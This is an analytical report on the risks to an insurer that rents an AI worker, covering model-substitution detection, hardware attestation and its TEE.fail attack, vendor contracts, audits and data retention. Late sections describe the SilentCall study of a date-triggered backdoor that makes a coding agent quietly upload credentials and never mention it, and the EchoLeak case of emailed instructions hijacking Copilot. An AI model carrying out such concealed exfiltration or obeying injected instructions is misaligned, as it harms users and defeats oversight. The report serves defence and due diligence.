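A vendor that replaces the model for a small share of requests is much harder to catch. If 1% of requests go to another model, 100 random checks include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But the insurer must also notice that the answer is unusual. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give a formula that includes both steps:

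$$P(\text{noticed}) = 1 - (1 - \varepsilon q)^m$$

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the other model, q is the chance that one of its answers looks unusual, and m is the number of checks. If only a quarter of the other model's answers look unusual, the chance of noticing falls from 63% to 22%. To have a 95% chance of noticing, the insurer would need about 1,200 checks instead of 300.

This still assumes that the genuine model never gives unusual answers. If 1% of its answers also look unusual, the substitution raises the share of unusual answers only from 1% to 1.24%. The insurer would then need about 21,000 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing the substitution and a 5% risk of a false alarm. At the highest price in Miao's cost analysis, that many short questions would cost only about $4.

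Zhang, Zhang and Qin tell models apart by asking them for random digits and strings. For the median pair of models that their method could tell apart well enough, they needed about 64 answers to detect a 5% share, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. Another 54 of the 272 pairs, mostly closely related models, were too similar. The method also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, because the providers ran it at different precision or with different software. So a difference in answers doesn't prove that the vendor has switched models.

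Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for such honest differences. Their method requires the weights of the advertised model, so it suits a customer that rents an open-weight model from a host. The customer runs its own copy on each answer it receives and computes how surprising the answer is to that copy:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token t, sₜ is the surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave to that token), Hₜ is the expected surprise, and σₜ² is its variance. The method first adjusts for the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, so that the whole batch averages near zero. It then counts the answers that score above 3. The limit comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

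The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. The table shows how often the method caught substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B in 200 requests like those of an ordinary user.

| Model that secretly answers some requests | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model of a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
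| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row shows why a customer should not rely on average performance. Doubling the number of requests did not improve that result. The method would not help much with a 1% share either, because the alarm in this setting requires more than five unusual answers in 200 and a 1% share would supply about two.

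One endpoint that openly adds its own instructions to every request failed 79% of checks with short answers and 99% with long ones. Mei's team counts such endpoints separately because they do serve the right model, but the insurer would still want the checks to flag them.

These calculations hold only if a check is as likely as any other request to reach the substitute. A vendor that recognizes the questions can send them to the genuine model, and an attacker who wants to inflate payments to one clinic might switch models only for that clinic's files. In either case, requests for random numbers would never reach the substitute, however many the insurer sent. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite work in which a weaker model learned to imitate the fingerprint of a better one. The insurer can make evasion harder by sending its checks from its normal account, through its normal harness, at varied times.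 It can also resubmit real claims with known results. If it rents an open-weight model, it could try Mei's method on the actual claims summaries, so the vendor would have no separate checks to recognize.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation replaces statistical evidence with a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running. It depends on confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (2026) explains that the machine's operating system cannot read or alter what is inside this area, even if an attacker controls the operating system. Full attestation for a rented AI worker would have five steps.

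| Step | What happens | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | The vendor publishes the software that runs the model, with hashes of the software and the weights | That somebody competent has read the code, and that this code produces the program with that hash |
| Measurement | The protected system computes hashes of what it loads | That the hashes cover the weights and the vendor's added instructions, not just the operating system |
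| Signature | The chip signs the hashes, together with a fresh random number from the customer, using a secret key | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody has extracted the key |
| Encrypted session | The customer encrypts its prompts so that only the attested program can read them | That the program doesn't pass the prompts on or forward the request to another model |
| Comparison | The customer's harness compares the signed hashes with the published ones before it sends anything | Its own harness, which must do this for every new session |

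The random number prevents the vendor from replaying an old signature. Without the encrypted session, the vendor could attest one machine and send the claims file to another.

Protection seems to slow the model only modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100 chip, protection reduced output by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy vendor works. They consider vendor adoption the main obstacle. A vendor would have to open its serving software to inspection and give customers a way to verify the hash of the weights.

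Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services were marketing confidential computing for AI by 2024, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Google announced protected machines with H100 chips in May 2025. The insurer could run an open-weight model on such a machine and check the hashes itself. But a model vendor on the same cloud might not use these machines, or might not give its customers the signed hashes. The insurer should ask the vendor whether the attestation covers the weights or only the virtual machine that loads them.

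### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which defeats the signature step. An attacker places a device between a server's memory modules and their slots, and records the encrypted data that passes through. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attacker can use these repetitions to work out secrets. According to CyberInsider, the equipment cost less than $1,000.

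The secrets include the keys that sign attestations. The attack works on current server protections from Intel and AMD, and SecurityWeek reports that it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which rely on those protections. With a stolen key, an attacker can run an AI model with no protection and still present a valid signature (The Hacker News, 2025). The insurer's harness would receive the expected hashes and send the medical report.

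Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access, and according to SC Media, neither company plans a fix. *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix, because such a fix would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor.

That is a reasonable limit if the customer fears an intruder on the network, who can't plug anything into a server, but it is less reassuring if the customer fears the company that runs the data center, whose staff can open the machines. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the vendor rents its computers, because the vendor would need the cloud provider's help to fake it. Some attacks don't need physical access. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's protections that used only software, and *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted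 Execution Environments* (2022) warns that indirect signals such as timing can expose attestation keys. The insurer should ask how quickly the vendor installs security updates, and have its harness reject signatures from machines without them.

### A genuine copy of a bad model

Even perfect attestation shows only which file is running, not whether it has a backdoor. If somebody poisoned the training data in March and the vendor computed the hash in June, the hash matches the poisoned model. Every signature will be valid, and the AI worker will still overpay when the trigger appears. Looking for the backdoor requires testing the model itself.

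Attestation is still valuable because it shows whether earlier test results apply to the model in use. An outside auditor with access to the vendor's weights could run tests that the insurer cannot, such as Microsoft's scanner, and publish the results with the hash of the file it tested. The insurer would check for that hash at the start of every session. If the vendor switched to version B, the hash would no longer match, and the harness would stop before sending any claims files.

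## Writing the contract and judging the vendor's audits

A customer can compare hashes only if the vendor publishes them, and it can rely on a pinned model name only if the vendor promises not to change the model behind it. The insurer gets these promises through the contract. A vendor with thousands of customers will probably offer its standard terms, and an insurer that pays 2 million dollars a year can't renegotiate all of them. It should focus mainly on clauses whose breach it could detect and clauses that make other breaches easier to detect.

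| Clause | What a breach could look like | Could the insurer detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses of data | The vendor trains its next model on claims files | Hardly ever, unless an employee talks or the new model repeats a recognizable file |
| Subcontractors | The vendor moves its logs to a company it hasn't named | Rarely, because the service looks the same from outside |
| Model changes | The vendor switches to version B without notice | Usually, if the switch affects all requests and the insurer runs regular checks |
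| Access to logs | The vendor deletes the record of an employee reading prompts | Only for events that the insurer's own harness also recorded |
| Audit rights | The vendor refuses an inspection, or hides a system from the auditor | A refusal is obvious, but a hidden system is not |
| Incident notice | The vendor learns that an intruder altered the weights and keeps quiet | Only if the news gets out some other way |
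| Liability | The vendor refuses to pay for a breach | Yes, but the insurer must first prove the breach |
| Continuity and exit | The vendor cuts off the service early, or keeps copies of the data afterwards | A cutoff is obvious at once, but kept copies almost never come to light |

The insurer can copy wording from two sets of rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), published on EUR-Lex, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain and keeps each firm fully responsible for meeting its own legal obligations.

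The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has written a contract clause for AI. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a "class deviation", which makes it binding policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. The rulemaking has no date yet. An earlier draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", a term similar to the demand behind the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. GSA had dropped that term by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

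The GSA clause covers only sales to the federal government, but a private insurer can ask for the same terms. A vendor that has already accepted them from GSA will find it hard to argue that it can't meet them.

### Data, subcontractors, model changes and logs

The data clause should let the vendor use the insurer's files only for the insurer's tasks and state how long the vendor may keep copies. It should also outrank the vendor's online terms, which the vendor can rewrite later. The GSA clause does this, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

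A vendor can learn a lot about a customer without opening its files. For example, an investor could infer something about an insurer's losses from a sudden rise in flood claims from one county. GSA protects this kind of information as "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how it works. The definition resembles a test proposed by the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman. One of her questions, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), was whether someone could draw a conclusion from many records that no single record reveals.

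Under DORA, the contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract important work and in which countries it will process and store data. The supplier must give notice before changing those locations. GSA's clause requires the main contractor to use its "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, but only subcontractors that handle government data must meet the clause's obligations themselves. Nvidia had argued for this approach in the public consultation, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

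That approach makes sense for leaks, but it misses some of the companies that could cause sabotage. A firm that writes training examples for the vendor never sees a claims file, yet it is much better placed to plant a backdoor than the company that stores the logs. The insurer should ask which outside companies worked on the model's post-training. If the vendor won't name them, it could at least promise to keep records of where its training data came from, so an investigator could use them later.

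The GSA clause gives the contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate, and the insurer sends about 2,300 tasks in that time. The contractor also judges whether a change is material, and a vendor that hasn't noticed a backdoor in version B won't report it. The insurer should therefore ask for notice before any change to the weights, their precision or the vendor's hidden instructions, and for the right to keep the old version until it has finished retesting. Repeating its 3,000 tests costs about $50,000 in fees. Doing so for four new versions a year would cost a tenth of the contract's value, so it is worth asking the vendor to run the tests for free.

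The clause on logs should cover records that only the vendor can produce, such as which model version answered each request and which employees opened the insurer's prompts. The insurer can compare the vendor's list of requests with its own, but it has no records of its own to check the staff access records against. It should ask for copies every day, because the vendor can't change a record unnoticed once the insurer has a copy.

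Vague promises are hard to enforce. The GSA clause reserves the government's right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what that meant. A promise that the model "will not sabotage the customer's work" has the same problem. The insurer could instead require the AI worker to get, say, 97% of a secret set of old claims right. DORA requires precise performance targets for services that support a firm's critical or important functions, which very likely include paying claims. Testing against such a target won't catch sabotage that only a rare trigger sets off, but it lets the insurer prove that the work has fallen below the agreed standard.

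### Audit rights and what a SOC 2 report examines

For critical or important functions, DORA gives the financial firm, its regulator and any auditor the firm appoints "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". It also lets the firm and the vendor agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the vendor's other clients. Thousands of clients may share a hosted model's computers, so the vendor will nearly always have a reason to offer something else, usually a SOC 2 report.

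An independent accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its system and its controls, which are the procedures meant to keep the system secure and reliable. The auditor must assess the controls for security and may also assess them for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

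Suppose the vendor requires two people to approve any change to the software or weights that serve customers. The auditor might pick 25 changes from the past year and check each for both approvals. If all 25 have them, the insurer has some evidence that a single disgruntled employee couldn't easily replace the model. By the rule of three, though, up to about 12% of all changes could still lack an approval.

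In this example, the auditor never gives the model a task. If the model already had a backdoor when two honest people approved it, the auditor would find both approvals in order and miss the backdoor.

Vendors can choose whether to include processing integrity, a category that seems closer to what the insurer needs because it covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. Even when they include it, the auditor tests the vendor's procedures, such as a check that every request gets a response, and doesn't examine whether $4,000 was the right payment for a broken wrist.

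The insurer should still read the report for its useful evidence about leaks, intruders and careless staff. The vendor chooses which system the auditor examines, so the insurer should check that the report's description of that system covers the computers that run the model. It should also read the list of controls that failed the auditor's tests and check whether the report excludes the cloud provider. Many reports also assume that customers have certain controls in place, such as promptly removing the accounts of people who leave.

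Two common certificates have similar limits. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how a company manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages its AI systems. A company can meet either standard without anyone searching its model for a backdoor.

### Audits of the model itself

Auditing a model for hidden behavior takes different skills from checking approvals. Under DORA's general rule, when a service is technically complex, the financial firm must verify that its auditors have the skills to assess it. For a rented AI worker, that means auditors who can search weights and training data, and preferably have done so before.

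A good audit report gives the hash of the weights that the auditors tested, describes the access they had, and states how often their methods find backdoors planted as a test. Microsoft published such a figure for its scanner, which found 36 of 41 backdoors of one kind. If auditors who have never tried their methods on a known backdoor find nothing, the insurer can't tell whether the model is clean or the methods don't work.

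The vendor may refuse to share details because they are trade secrets. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring. An outside auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can solve much of this problem, since the vendor can show the auditor what it won't show its customers.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to have outside auditors monitor the safety of their models. Each company has until December 31, 2026 to hire an auditor and set up an internal safety team, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

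This could be useful evidence about a model that breaks out of its permitted environment, but it is less relevant to a model that inflates payments to one clinic using only the tools the insurer gave it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

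An insurer that signs with one of the six in January should ask who the auditor is, whether the auditor can inspect the weights, and whether customers may read the findings. It should also ask who can dismiss the auditor, because an auditor the vendor chooses and pays has a reason to avoid reporting bad news.

### Incident notice and the EU AI Act

Contracts often define a security incident as unauthorized access to the customer's data. Under that definition, a vendor that discovers a backdoor in its model doesn't have to report it. The insurer should widen the definition to include tampering with the weights or training data, the discovery of hidden behavior, and evidence that the model has deliberately done bad work for any customer. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the GSA clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of its terms, and the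 insurer could ask for the same deadline. Under DORA, the supplier must also help the firm during an incident, either for free or at a price agreed beforehand.

No deadline helps with an incident that the vendor hasn't discovered, so the insurer should have a right to suspend the AI worker on suspicion alone. Will reports that the final GSA clause lets the government do this at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the performance problems. The insurer should pay no fees, or at least limited ones, during a suspension, so that cost doesn't discourage it from using the right.

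The EU AI Act of 2024 also requires incident reports, but mostly to regulators. The developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) must test the model, protect it against intruders and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fines do not go to customers, and the Act does not require the developer to send its incident reports to every insurer that uses the model.

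The Act gives a company that builds its own AI system around a general-purpose model the right to documentation of the model's abilities and limits, including the type and origin of its training data. This right probably covers an insurer that writes its own harness but not one that rents a finished agent. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

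The Act deals with sabotage most directly in its rules for high-risk systems. These systems must resist attempts to poison their training data or the ready-made models they build on, and they need human oversight. An outside supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the company that builds the system. In insurance, the high-risk category covers risk assessment and pricing for people's life and health policies. Summarizing a claim for a broken wrist probably falls outside it, but using the same AI worker to price health insurance would fall within it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, so the insurer's lawyers need to check which dates now apply. Even if the insurer's use of the AI worker isn't high-risk, it can copy the requirements into its contract.

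### What a breach would cost the vendor

Vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees for one year, which would be 2 million dollars for this insurer. Suppose the insurer has a 10% chance of detecting a breach and proving it in court. The penalty that the vendor should expect is then:

$$p \times \min(\text{loss}, \text{cap}) = 0.10 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$200{,}000$$

The contractual penalty isn't enough to deter the vendor if the breach is worth more than $200,000 to it. Suppose a planted flaw exposes every claims file the insurer holds and costs it $50 million. If the insurer wins its case, it recovers at most 4% of the loss. When breaches it never proves are included, its average recovery is at most 0.4%.

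Even without a cap on liability, the vendor's expected penalty would be only 5 million dollars, a tenth of the loss. The vendor would have to pay 500 million dollars, or 250 years of fees, for every proven breach of this size to make the expected penalty match the loss, and no vendor would sign that. But if the cap stays at 2 million dollars and better evidence raises the insurer's chance of proving a breach from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty rises to 1 million dollars, the same as if the cap had gone up to 10 million. A vendor is more likely to agree to daily logs than to a fivefold increase in its liability cap.

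The insurer should also ask for an exception to the cap for deliberate wrongdoing. Some legal systems refuse to enforce a cap in such cases anyway. Suppose the insurer could prove intent in one of every ten breaches it can prove, and would then recover the full $50 million. The expected penalty becomes 9% of $2 million plus 1% of $50 million, or $680,000, more than three times the earlier figure. The exception should cover deliberate acts by the vendor's employees, because otherwise the vendor could escape the exception by blaming one person.

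These sums concern only the vendor's incentives. A foreign intelligence officer or a dishonest employee doesn't pay the vendor's damages, and neither does a model with aims of its own. Liability can still reduce those risks by giving the vendor a reason to screen its staff and guard its weights.

### Whether reputation is enough

Some would argue that the insurer should worry less about the liability cap, because the vendor has far more to lose in sales. Suppose a vendor has 10 billion dollars in yearly sales and would lose a tenth of them if customers learned it had sabotaged their work. That loss would be 1 billion dollars, 500 times the cap. Even with a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 100 million dollars, which it would be foolish to risk for one insurer's files. On this view, the contract only has to make the vendor's promises clear, because a vendor that breaks them will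 lose business.

This is a strong argument against harm that people would notice, but a much weaker one against hidden harm, because the vendor's expected loss shrinks with the chance of exposure. If the vendor secretly trains on claims files with only a 0.1% chance of being caught, the expected loss falls to $1 million. The training data, or the goodwill of a government that wants access to it, could be worth more than that.

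Customers also have to believe that the harm was deliberate. If the insurer finds a gap in a login check, the vendor can call it an ordinary bug, apologize and fix it, and few customers will leave. The vendor may also pay compensation on condition that the insurer keeps quiet.

A vendor's concern for its reputation best deters misconduct that many employees know about, since any of them could expose it. It is therefore a stronger deterrent to a policy of training on customers' files, which would involve engineers, lawyers and managers, than to a backdoor, which might involve only one person.

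The insurer can make the risk to the vendor's reputation a stronger deterrent by refusing any confidentiality term that would stop the insurer from reporting a suspected breach to regulators or warning other customers. This would do an honest vendor very little harm. This freedom to speak, the right to suspend, prior notice of changes and daily logs together probably deserve more bargaining effort than a higher cap.

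### Continuity and exit

Neither the threat of damages nor concern for its reputation will keep a vendor's service running if a government orders the vendor to stop. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until July 1. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice, although the administration has not published its framework.

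If the insurer had depended on one of those models, it would have had to find another way to do more than 6,000 tasks in those 19 days. At half an hour per task, it would have needed about 30 extra full-time employees. It probably couldn't have claimed compensation, because contracts usually excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from delivering.

DORA requires financial firms to prepare for the loss of a supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must document and test exit plans, identify alternatives, and secure a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. A transition period helps if the vendor raises its prices or goes out of business slowly. It would not have helped in June, because Anthropic was not free to keep supplying the models. The insurer would have needed a substitute that was ready to use the same day.

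An older model from the same vendor is the cheapest substitute, and it might have been enough in June, since the order covered only the two newest models. It offers no protection if the vendor fails or loses the insurer's trust. A second American vendor covers those cases, but the US government could restrict both vendors, and OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An open-weight model on the insurer's own computers is the hardest to take away, but the insurer has to secure and maintain it. Two vendors that rent computers from the same cloud provider could fail together, and DORA also requires firms to consider whether their suppliers are closely connected.

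Testing a substitute on the insurer's 3,000 old tasks would cost roughly $50,000 at the current price per task. The insurer could then send it 2% of the live work, or 200 tasks a month, to check that the harness, permissions and instructions still work with it. Having a substitute ready also makes it easier to suspend the main AI worker on a suspicion that may turn out to be wrong.

The exit clause should settle who pays for the move and what happens to the data. After a termination for cause, GSA caps what the contractor owes for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, which would be $500,000 on a contract the size of the insurer's. The vendor should return the insurer's data in a usable format and certify that it has deleted its copies. The insurer can check the returned files but can't verify the deletion, so it should limit the data it sends from the start.

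## Limiting what data can leave by ordinary routes

The simplest leak from a hosted model happens in normal use, because the vendor's computers must receive a document to process it. For the broken-wrist claim, they receive the claim form, the policy wording and the medical report, often several times over. How much this matters depends on how long the vendor keeps its copies, who may read them, and whether it trains new models on them.

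### What two large vendors keep

OpenAI says that since March 2023 it hasn't trained its models on data sent through its API (the interface a customer's software uses to reach a model) unless the customer agrees. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company never trains on retained data without express permission.

OpenAI by default keeps logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people. Anthropic says it doesn't keep conversations by default, except with its most capable models. But it also calls 30-day retention the "standard" setting on the same page, so the insurer should check the setting on its own account.

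Both vendors also offer approved customers zero data retention, which means they store no prompts or answers once they have responded to a request. The table shows what this promise does not cover.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that the vendor runs | Transcripts stay until the customer deletes them | Data stays until the customer deletes it |
| Uploaded files | Stay until deleted or expired | Stay until deleted or expired |
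| Flagged content | Up to two years for prompts and answers that safety systems flag | Images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review |
| Outside tools | The tool provider's own terms apply | The tool provider's own terms apply |
| Newest models | The most capable ones require 30-day retention unless Anthropic authorizes an exception | OpenAI may exclude a model for a particular customer, with written notice |

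The first row matters most for a rented AI worker. A customer that rents a finished agent from either vendor can't get zero retention, but one that connects its own harness to the model usually can. A single developer could still undo that arrangement by switching on file uploads. Anthropic blocks such features under its separate arrangement for US health data, but not for customers with zero retention. The insurer's harness should therefore reject requests that use these features.

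An insurer's claims file about an assault or a poisoning could plausibly set off a safety filter by accident, and Anthropic could then keep the file for two years. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks even when it stores no conversations.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including for customers that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, of which the newest are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The rule also applies when a customer uses the models through a cloud provider, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

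Anthropic argues that it can't recognize some attacks from a single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

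Retention can also protect the customer. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that customer's own systems, and it caught several of these attackers only by comparing many requests over time.

The drawback is that another company holds a month of confidential files. At 10,000 tasks a month, the vendor would hold about 10,000 of the insurer's tasks at any moment, whereas with zero retention it would hold only the few in progress. Anyone who broke into the archive would get them all. Anthropic says its staff can't read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and they can't alter the log that records their access. Anthropic still expected customers to dislike the rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires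 data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report, which says the decision could "pose real risks to our business success".

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a different approach, in which a system looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

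Anthropic announced something similar in September. Banks and other regulated customers had told the company that they would have to notify their own clients if another firm held data, and that strict rules limit who may see some of it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the resulting system, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the alerts. Pogorelec reports that a public beta opened in November 2026 and that the alerts contain no prompts or answers. Until the system is ready for everyone, Anthropic lets some customers use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work, but it can withdraw this option.

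The two new systems suggest that safety is a reason to store data for a month, but not necessarily to store it with the vendor. An insurer that has a choice should prefer its own storage, because a thief who broke into the vendor's archive wouldn't find the claims files. The vendor's machines would still process every prompt in readable form, and the automated monitor would have to read what the customer has stored.

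### When a court overrides a promise to delete

A vendor may promise in good faith to delete data and then not be allowed to. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request that OpenAI save everything, and asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. She was not satisfied with its answers.

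On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, writing that the order made it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments". She declined, and the district judge upheld the order on June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

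According to OpenAI, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the order covered API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu customers. If the insurer had used the API on ordinary terms, OpenAI would have had to save the outputs of nearly 45,000 tasks over the 136 days the duty lasted.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

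A vendor that has to preserve data doesn't necessarily have to give it to the other side. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, but those had to be de-identified, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that none came from API or business customers. The insurer's files would probably have stayed in a locked archive, but the insurer believed no such archive existed, and the files would have been there because of a lawsuit in which it had no part. Zero retention protects the customer better here because the vendor has nothing to preserve, although Anthropic's version makes an exception for data that the law requires it to keep.

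### SilentCall, a model that makes one extra call

An agent can also send data to someone other than the vendor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that does this without changing the agent's answer to the user.

The researchers started with about 9,000 conversations in which a coding assistant completes tasks by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system date was before 2026. The poisoned version had a date in 2026 and one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials to an outside storage account. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the assistant's closing message never mentioned the upload. The researchers then fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on both versions.

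The models made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests when the date was in 2026 and on at most 0.6% when it was earlier. In 95% to 97% of cases, the malicious call came alongside the command the user wanted, so the work was still done. None of the 1,000 answers that each model gave in the main test mentioned the upload. An untrained model with the same upload in its history mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the models had learned not to mention it.

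The attacker needed far more poisoned examples than the 250 documents that Souly's team used to make a model produce gibberish. The attack never worked with fewer than 750 examples, and the backdoor became common once there were about 1,000. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the models often made the call without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch. The attacker here is whoever trains or repackages the model, so a customer that downloads a compressed copy of a well-known model from a stranger is exposed even if the original developer is honest.

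Because the upload has to pass through the harness, Pallakonda and colleagues proposed checking every tool call before it runs. A small classifier first takes about 4 milliseconds to label the call safe, suspicious or critical. If the call is labeled critical, a language model checks whether the user's request in the conversation justifies it.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls stopped | Average time per call |
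|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

Every malicious call in the test was the same upload to the same address. The perfect scores therefore show that the surrounding conversation didn't keep the monitor from catching that upload, but not that the monitor would catch a different theft. The false alarms are more informative, because the harmless calls included thousands of different commands.

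Suppose each of the insurer's tasks involves 20 tool calls, or 200,000 a month in total. The recommended monitor, with Qwen3.5-2B, would stop about 3,500 harmless calls a month. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take around 115 hours. The monitor's checks would also add ten seconds to each task. The false-alarm rate might well be lower for claims work, because it uses a narrower range of commands than programming. Using gpt-5-nano instead would cut false alarms by more than half, but it would send every suspicious conversation to another outside company.

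A customer with the weights can also run the model at a very high temperature to look for a backdoor. At that setting, the backdoored models made the malicious call in 2% to 4% of conversations without the trigger, while a clean model never did. However, the researchers recognized the call because they already knew what it looked like.

### EchoLeak and Salesloft Drift

Data can leave through an agent even if nobody has tampered with the model. EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. An attacker sent the employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image whose web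 address contained the stolen text, and the employee's browser sent that text out when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own servers. A great many organizations used the product, but Microsoft said no customers had been affected, so there are no known thefts through EchoLeak.

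The Salesloft Drift thefts did far more damage with a simpler method. Drift is Salesloft's AI chatbot for sales teams, and many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection used tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. Attackers stole the tokens and used them from August 8 to 18, 2025, to export records directly from Salesforce. Google's threat researchers estimated that the campaign may have reached more than 700 organizations. The thieves then searched the exported text for passwords and cloud keys. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in its stolen data.

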